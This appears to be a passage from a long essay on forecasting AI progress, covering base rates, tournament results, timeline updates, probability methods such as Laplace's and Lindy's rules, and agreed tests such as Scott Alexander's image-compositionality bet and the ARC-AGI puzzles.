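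Steven Byrnes answered Bouchard that if somebody in 2018 had described the AI of 2025, including its performance on olympiad mathematics, nearly everyone would have called the description extremely unlikely. Bouchard replied that a lot of progress isn't necessarily enough progress. That is fair, but Bouchard's own examples are just as inconclusive, because a few failures to reach goals on time don't show how much progress the next seven years will bring.

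### Counting a whole set

To get a usable base rate, somebody has to count a set of claims that nobody selected by outcome. In practice this means:

1. Decide which past claims are comparable before looking at how they turned out.
2. Take all of them, or a sample drawn by a rule that ignores the result.
3. Fix what counts as right, late and wrong, using the original wording.
4. Report how many claims are still open as well as how many have failed.
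5. Start from the resulting frequency, then adjust it for specific ways in which the new case differs.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, drawn from 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. More than a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and predictions whose deadlines had passed looked much like those that were still open. If forecasters in the 1960s and the 2000s both expected human-level AI in about twenty years, their dates probably didn't depend much on how close it was.

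The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and many people repeated this. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, traced the result to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had thought that one column marked experts, but it recorded something else, and they acknowledged the mistake. The pattern of dates didn't depend on that column, so it is still a good reason to distrust a forecast of "about twenty years" when the forecaster can't explain the number. But it doesn't show that experts know nothing about when AI will arrive.

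In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts researchers studied how often a technology jumps far ahead of its trend. They examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships, the range of guns and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. For example, if the record for bridge spans had been growing by two metres a year and a new bridge added 200 metres, that would be a 100-year jump. They found ten events with clear jumps of more than a century.

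Ten jumps in 38 trends is about one jump for every four trends, though some trends had more than one. Estimating the chance of a jump next year requires a base rate per year. If the trends lasted 150 years on average (an invented figure), that would be ten jumps in 5,700 trend-years, or a one in 570 chance per trend each year. Both rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked at trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

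The result also depends on the measure. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts looked for sudden progress and not for stalls, so its results don't show how often a trend ends as the airspeed record did.

### Questions set in advance

The cleanest way to avoid selection is to ask forecasters questions before anyone knows the answers and then score every question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts, mostly in the risks the tournament covered. In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,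 which scores the 38 questions settled by then.

Overall the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, but both underestimated AI progress. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median forecast was 2035 among the superforecasters and 2030 among the experts. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

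There were also questions about three AI benchmarks. These were the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same people expected too much from climate technology. They thought hydrogen from renewable energy would become cheaper than it did, and that machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would spread faster than they did. So their error about AI can't have come simply from a general habit of expecting too little from technology.

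Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed a later period, the 18 months to October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

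| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
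| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, some 28 years earlier than that, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

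Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the same number of percentage points each year will therefore forecast much too low once a score leaves the bottom of the range.

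### Whether the next forecasts will be too low as well

The misses in Todd's results aren't independent, which is one problem with using them to correct every current forecast. If AI as a whole speeds up, forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so five misses with a common cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Forecasters also learn. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate. If other people now extend the faster trend too, their forecasts will no longer be too low for the same reason, and they will be too high if progress slows.

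The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, shows how quickly the direction of the error can change. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had reached only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group has since moved its dates in both directions, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report:

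| Date of forecast | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superintelligence moved about three years later, to 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI better than the best human researchers now likely in 2027 |

Anybody who looked at this record in February 2026 might have concluded that the group was always too fast and added a few years to its dates. Nine months later the group itself had moved sharply the other way. (The milestones in the table differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable.)

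Forecasts from surveys and models have moved more consistently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a well-known 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra that put AGI around the 2050s. Most of the model's assumptions were right, including that growth in computing power would drive progress, but its date now looks about twenty years too late.

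These are changes of opinion, however, and nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses. A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is some evidence of skill, but AGI may depend on things that benchmarks don't measure.

The underestimates were also limited to certain quantities. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Hanania similarly writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who said AI would get much better very fast have clearly been correct, but that he can't yet see the transformation of the world that many of them also predicted.

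Two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same scenario. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Naam compares it with real work inside AI companies such as Google, where AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. By that standard, the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could handle by more than a hundredfold. Its creators had warned that such a gap might exist.

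It seems reasonable to modestly raise forecasts of benchmark scores and similar quantities for the next year or so, especially if they still assume the rate of progress from before 2024. The record gives much less reason to correct forecasts about the economy, and hardly any to conclude that AI will reach a goal nobody has measured.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is one of the most aggressive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

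Their main new evidence was METR's study of the speed-up at Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They responded partly by keeping the same model and selecting the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In the median of these, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027.

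That result deserves some caution, because it comes from the few simulations that happened to match a surprising outcome, and the group hasn't determined why its model was wrong. But simpler extrapolations that don't rely on those simulations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts, which it considered commercially sensitive.

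In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt how much of the speed-up AI had caused. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company also gives them more computing power for experiments, which speeds up progress too. According to a model he cites, doubling the growth of experimental computing would by itself make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

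Tadepalli also tests the claim that AI makes each researcher seven times faster. If that were true, then on his assumptions Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team members to keep using the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect was larger, but not by much.

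His most important objection would stand even if METR's estimate were exactly right. The study concerns how fast AI can improve AI research. Lifland and colleagues assume that outperforming experts at virtually everything is simply a further milestone of AI research. Sceptics expect it to depend on things that faster research may not supply, such as data from other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

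Zvi takes a position between these views in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks dismissing the possibility of superintelligence that year would be a clear mistake, but he also worries that some people now expect it. He recommends preparing for both cases, because a small change in how fast exponential progress speeds up can shift the dates a lot.

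## Put a probability on the claim

Calling a goal impossible or inevitable means giving it a probability of 0 or 1. Hardly anyone can justify either number, because even a very good argument may contain a mistake. New evidence can raise a probability from 1% to 90%, but under the standard rules for updating probabilities, it can never change a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who starts at 0 would have to stay there even after seeing the goal reached.

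### Allow for a flaw in the argument

When an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this:

> P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is flawed) × P(flawed)

They were writing about catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but the formula works for any claim. Suppose a sound version of some argument would make a goal impossible. If we trust the argument at 90%, and would give the goal even odds if the argument failed, then

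> P(X) = 0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

so the goal still has a 5% chance. By the same calculation, an equally trusted argument that the goal is certain supports only 95%.

The answer depends on two guesses, how far we trust the argument and how likely the goal would be without it. For an argument that a goal is impossible, the chance of reaching the goal comes out as follows:

| Trust in the argument | Goal 10% likely if it fails | Goal 50% likely if it fails | Goal 90% likely if it fails |
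|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

If the argument fails, the probability should be roughly what we would have given if nobody had made the argument. For example, finding the mistake in Bickerton's rocket calculation was a reason to go back to the probability people gave a Moon landing before he published, but not in itself a reason to expect one.

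To help with the other guess, Ord and colleagues collected some error rates. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws must be higher, since journals don't retract every flawed paper. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Sweeping arguments about what a technology can ever do get much less checking than these papers, so 90% seems generous for most of them.

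It also helps to split the question into parts. An argument is sound only if its background theory is good enough, its model fits the case and its calculations are correct:

> P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculations)

Bickerton's theory and arithmetic were right, but he assumed the fuel would escape from the Earth along with the payload. In 1954 American physicists made a similar mistake with a hydrogen bomb. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

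A computer can check a proof's calculations almost perfectly, but it can't check whether the theorem describes the goal that people are arguing about. Suppose we give the calculations a 99.9% chance of being right, the theory 99%, and the fit between theorem and goal 60%. The argument then has about a 59% chance of being sound. If we give the goal even odds should the argument fail, its overall chance is about 20%. Michael Guerzhoy's objection to the theorem about learning human behaviour from data concerned this fit, and he found no fault with the mathematics of the underlying puzzle.

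A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. Even if they didn't evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If we trust two independent arguments at 90% each, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But two arguments that AI can't reach human intelligence may both assume that text leaves out something essential about the physical world. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments fail, so the second adds very little.

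### Start from a record of failure

For many disputed goals, every attempt so far has failed. Nobody has built AGI, for example, in the 70 years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually treated as the start of AI research. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to get a probability from a record of failures like this.

Laplace assumed that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next *m* attempts all fail is

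> (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

> m / (n + m + 1)

If each year counts as one attempt, *n* is 70, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began with this rule and then explained its flaws. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting one attempt a month instead of one a year raises the chance within ten years from 91% to 99%.

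After 70 years of failure, the length of an attempt hardly affects the estimate. Monthly attempts give a 12.5% chance of success in the next decade, and yearly attempts give 12.3%. The unrealistic estimate for the first year matters more, because an estimate that starts far too high will still be too high after we lower it for each failure.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a more realistic chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of success within *m* years, after *n* years of failure, becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). This is Laplace's rule when N is 2. Other values give very different results:

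| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1% |

Davidson chose N by looking at comparable efforts. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also used a finding that notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. He settled on about 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He called these comparisons fairly weak.

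He then questioned whether to count calendar years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown so quickly that one recent year contains far more research effort than one in the 1960s. Under central assumptions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

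Laplace's rule can't support an impossibility claim, however long the record of failure. The chance it gives of success within *m* more trials, m/(n + m + 1), approaches 1 as *m* grows, so eventual success is built into the rule. Davidson corrected for this by setting aside some probability for AGI being impossible. If someone started with 20% on impossibility and a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, the failures up to 2020 would raise the 20% only to 23%. With a first-year chance of 1/10, they would raise it to 67%. Decades without success are therefore much stronger evidence against a goal if people had good reason to expect it quickly than if it was always going to be hard.

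A commenter quoted in the forum post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" of building AGI isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. That is a reasonable objection to the precise numbers, but not to the broader lesson that the starting assumption matters more than the number of failures.

Davidson chose the more serious limitation deliberately. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they hadn't yet succeeded. This person would know nothing about language models or about AI proving famous conjectures. A few per cent is therefore a starting point, and anyone who has followed the past few years has good reason to assign a much higher probability.

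### Lindy's rule

A similar method can estimate how long a run of success will last. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special moment, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, the time left is three times the time already passed, and at the end it is a third. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

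The general rule follows in the same way. Suppose a process has lasted *a* years and will last T years in total. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The process ends within the next *t* years if T is less than a + t, which means that a/T is more than a/(a + t). The probability of this is

> P(ends within t) = t / (t + a)

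Setting *t* equal to *a* gives 50%, which is Lindy's rule that a process whose mechanism is unknown has an even chance of lasting for as long again as it already has.

In the essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI progress. He dates the current trend from 2019, so it is seven years old and has a 2/(2 + 7), or 22%, chance of ending within two years. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies the rule to the search for a method as important as the transformer. The transformer is nine years old, so he gives such a method a 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, chance of arriving within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

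#### Median, not average

Alexander at one point says that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has, but his figures require the median. The average remaining life under this formula is infinite, because a few processes last so long that they outweigh all the others. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the two versions are incompatible. If the average remaining life always equals the present age, the chance of surviving another *t* years is (a/(a + t))², which falls much faster than under the median rule. A seven-year trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years instead of 22%, and its median remaining life would be just under three years.

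#### Is the present a random moment?

The physicist Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's derivation doesn't support predictions about anything whose age we know. If people visit walls at random, half of visits will fall in the first half of a wall's life. But once a visitor knows how old a particular wall is, the prediction should depend on how long such walls usually last. The visitor should rule out every lifetime shorter than the wall's present age and keep the relative odds of the others. By Gott's reasoning, a 60-year-old would have an even chance of reaching 120.

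In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by mid-2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

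Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reports a more favourable test. He had predicted with 95% confidence how much longer each of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993 would stay in office, and about 94.6% of the predictions came true. But the predicted ranges were wide, running from 1/39 of the leader's time in office so far to 39 times it. For a leader who had governed for four years, that means anything from about five weeks to 156 years. Gott also included every leader, however long they had served, and Caves agrees that the rule works for a sample chosen that way. The test is therefore weak evidence that the rule works for a single trend that somebody picks because it has become famous.

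Ord gives a better justification, which doesn't assume the present is a random moment. Suppose a process has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year, and every value from 0 up to some maximum is equally likely. The longer the process survives, the more likely it is that the chance is low. For a process that has lasted long enough, the result is very close to t/(t + a), so Lindy's rule is roughly Laplace's rule in continuous time. Lindy's rule fails if the chance of ending can't fall below some minimum, or if it rises exponentially with age, as it does for old people and dogs.

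Caves concludes that Lindy's rule is the best available guide only when we can't identify any relevant time scale. For AI we often can. As an invented example, suppose a seven-year-old trend depends on developers tripling their spending on training each year, and they now spend $1 billion a year. In ten and a half years they would be spending about $100 trillion a year, close to the output of the whole world economy. Lindy's rule gives the trend a 40% chance of lasting another ten and a half years, but anyone who knows about the spending should put the chance near zero.

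#### Which process to time

The rule also gives very different answers depending on when the clock starts:

| Process | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to build AGI, since 1956 | 70 years | 3% |
| Growth in language models' abilities, since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster growth in METR's time horizons, since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

People on opposite sides can therefore cite the same rule. Someone who expects AGI soon can say that AI progress will probably continue for another seven years, and someone who doesn't can say that the failure to build AGI will probably continue for another seventy. Both calculate correctly but time different things, so a forecaster who uses the rule should explain why they chose to time one rather than the other.

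Alexander's 22% is the chance that the trend "ends" by changing shape in any way, including speeding up, so the chance of a stall should be lower. His 25% is the chance that somebody finds another method as important as the transformer. For AGI to follow, that method would also have to be good enough, and developers would need time to build it up. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to make the wait for a new method shorter than the rule implies. He may be right, but finding a method sooner doesn't make it more likely to be good enough.

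### Multiply the conditions, then add other routes

An inevitability claim usually depends on the trend continuing, the measure being relevant to the goal, and nothing outside the trend stopping it. To get the chance that all three conditions are met, a forecaster multiplies their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold.

Suppose somebody claims that AI will certainly be able to do a software engineer's whole job by the end of 2029, because time horizons are growing so fast. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

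1. Time horizons reach a month of work by then: 80%.
2. If they do, a system with that time horizon can do the whole job: 40%.
3. If so, no war, law or shortage of chips prevents it: 90%.

The product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 29%. The result would be certain only if all three numbers were 100%. Even at 95% each, the product is about 86%. The breakdown also shows that the second number is the one most worth arguing about here. More evidence that time horizons are growing would do little to change the result.

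But 29% is the chance of success by only one route. AI might also learn the job through a new method, or through more training on real work, without reaching a time horizon of a month. The first two conditions together have a 32% chance, so this route fails in the other 68% of cases. If another route would succeed in a quarter of those, that adds 17 percentage points, for a total of 49%. A war or a law could block any of the routes, so the whole sum must be multiplied by the 90%, which gives a final probability of about 44%.

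Multiplication can also make almost anything look unlikely. If a forecaster divides a goal into ten conditions and gives each one 80%, the product is 11%. At 90% each, it is 35%. Most people would find it hard to say whether a condition's probability is 80% or 90%, yet the choice changes the answer by a factor of three. People also tend to avoid numbers like 98%, even when they are warranted. Some forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy, though others reply that multiplying is correct and the mistake is in the probabilities.

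A common mistake is to treat conditions as independent when they aren't. Two conditions that each have a 50% chance will both hold 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always occur together. If AI learns to complete month-long programming tasks, it will probably also have become better at planning and catching its own errors. A forecaster who bases the probabilities of those improvements on AI's abilities today, and then multiplies them, will get too low a number.

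Davidson found that dividing AGI into separate requirements needn't lower its probability at all. He compared a single goal that had a 4.2% chance by 2036 with a version made up of 100 independent requirements, keeping the chance of success within the first century of research the same. The chance by 2036 rose to 6.9%. Having to meet many requirements makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the probability falls later. (He assumed only that at least one requirement was still unmet in 2020. Knowing that many were would have lowered the result.)

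Impossibility claims also depend on several conditions, because every route to the goal has to fail. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is only about 35%. But the routes may not be independent either, and if they tend to fail together, this figure is too low. For example, ten proposals for AGI that all need the same undiscovered idea should count as little more than one route.

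### Who has to prove what

People often try to settle these disputes by arguing about who has the burden of proof. Alexander puts it on anyone who says that AI's rising abilities will never reach some alarming level. He wants them either to offer a model of AI progress and explain where existing models go wrong, or to say why they don't accept Lindy's rule as a default.

That seems a fair demand to make of someone who says "never", but Lindy's rule doesn't automatically favor the other side. If the level is four years away at the current rate, a seven-year trend has a 64% chance of lasting long enough. If it is ten years away, the chance is 41%, so the rule would support someone who said the trend probably won't get there. Even if it did, it would still be unclear whether a system at that level could do what people fear.

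Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive, but a forecaster can just say 40%. If an argument that a goal is impossible fails, the probability of reaching the goal returns to what it was without the argument, not to 1. Likewise, the failure of an argument for inevitability doesn't reduce it to 0. Anyone who wants to raise or lower the probability should give a reason, and a bigger change needs a better reason.

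Sometimes the evidence supports only a very wide range. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could transform the world, but he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict the date precisely.

What to do depends on the stakes as well as the probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers had warned against. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers had in effect asked his team to prove that the launch was unsafe rather than, as was usual, that it was safe. The paper points out that the probabilities in such cases are nearly always rough and disputed, but that people have to use them whenever doing nothing is an option. If a precaution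 costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%. Someone who is 95% sure that AI will never reach a dangerous level may still have good reason to prepare in case it does.

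## Agree on a test and revise on the result

Anyone who gives a claim a probability should be able to say what would change it. Bare claims of "never" and "certainly" make this hard, because events can't confirm the first, and can't refute the second if nobody has said by when. Two people who disagree can get round both problems by agreeing on a test before anyone knows the result. They need to name:

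1. the ability, as tasks that somebody could actually set
2. the systems that may attempt them, including tools, number of tries and human help
3. the date
4. the judge
5. the result that would count against each side, and roughly how much

Someone who says "never" presumably thinks AI is very unlikely to do the tasks within three years, while someone who says "certainly" usually thinks it has a fair chance. Their predictions for a date three years away will therefore often differ.

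### A bet about pictures

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, could usually draw everything in a request but often combined the parts wrongly. When Scott Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. The ability to combine parts correctly is called compositionality, and Alexander expected a few months of ordinary research to achieve most of it. A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world. He thought the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

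They bet $100 on terms described in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image generator five requests, such as an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and have it draw ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five requests, at least one image was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

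These terms were fairly lenient. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have had a 65% chance of passing each request and a 77% chance of passing at least three.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had passed three requests. But he was judging his own bet, and he had changed the requests. Imagen couldn't be used to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, which the original terms didn't mention. He then excused a robot that hardly looked like a farmer, arguing that the substitution had made the request harder. Readers objected. Staff at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, looked at the pictures and passed only the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

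In January 2024 Surge AI gave a newer model, DALL-E 3, two out of five. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would win during 2023. In December 2024 Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, while the forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four. Sensible people's scores could therefore differ by one or two points on a bet that required three to win.

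The final result was much clearer. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

#### What each side concluded

Alexander concluded that "real understanding" is matching very deep patterns, so people and AI differ in degree, not in kind. He wrote that every time someone had named a thing AI could never do without real understanding, AI had done it by matching patterns better. He also reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox wearing lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He suspected the model was struggling like a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

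In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had "mastered" image compositionality. The five requests had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Within minutes Marcus found new requests that GPT-4o failed. For example, when asked for a stage with a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, GPT-4o gave the person two arms and the bear two heads.

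Marcus is right that five requests can't show mastery. Surge AI had raised a similar doubt when it judged DALL-E 3, asking how well the bet measured image understanding. But the result counts heavily against Vitor's claim. Hardly anyone thinks general intelligence had arrived by June 2025, so a problem that GPT-4o could solve was not as hard as general intelligence.

AI models have since succeeded at some of Marcus's own examples. In June 2025, he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. The following April, Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican. Marcus might reply that the horse and astronaut were famous by then too.

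He has also made a new prediction, that clear failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. This prediction needs agreed terms too. He had found half a dozen failures in under an hour, all of them obvious to a teenager, so the two sides could give a sceptic one hour with the best public model on 31 December 2027. The sceptic would win by finding six requests that the model fails and that most of a panel of teenagers could judge correctly. Using new requests would also remove the worry that the model had been trained on the old ones.

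Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) describes one such test, First Proof, in which 11 mathematicians chose ten problems they had recently solved but not published. They encrypted their solutions, posted the problems on 5 February 2026 and promised to reveal the answers eight days later. AI companies couldn't train on the answers, and the organisers couldn't change them afterwards.

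### Puzzles that scaling was not supposed to solve

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every object falls to the bottom. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, remembering old answers should be little help. Chollet argued that making language models bigger would not give them this kind of abstraction, and for about five years the scores supported his claim. In 2024 GPT-4o still solved only about 5% of the puzzles.

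In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 88% at roughly $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher at about $12 per puzzle. Chollet's claim about size alone still held, since the gain came from training models to reason and letting them work for longer. But it was wrong to conclude from the low scores that language models were a dead end.

Chollet's team replaced the test with a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24%. The leading entries used "refinement loops", in which the system writes a solution to each puzzle, checks it against the examples and improves it. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.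 The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% using open-source AI without internet access.

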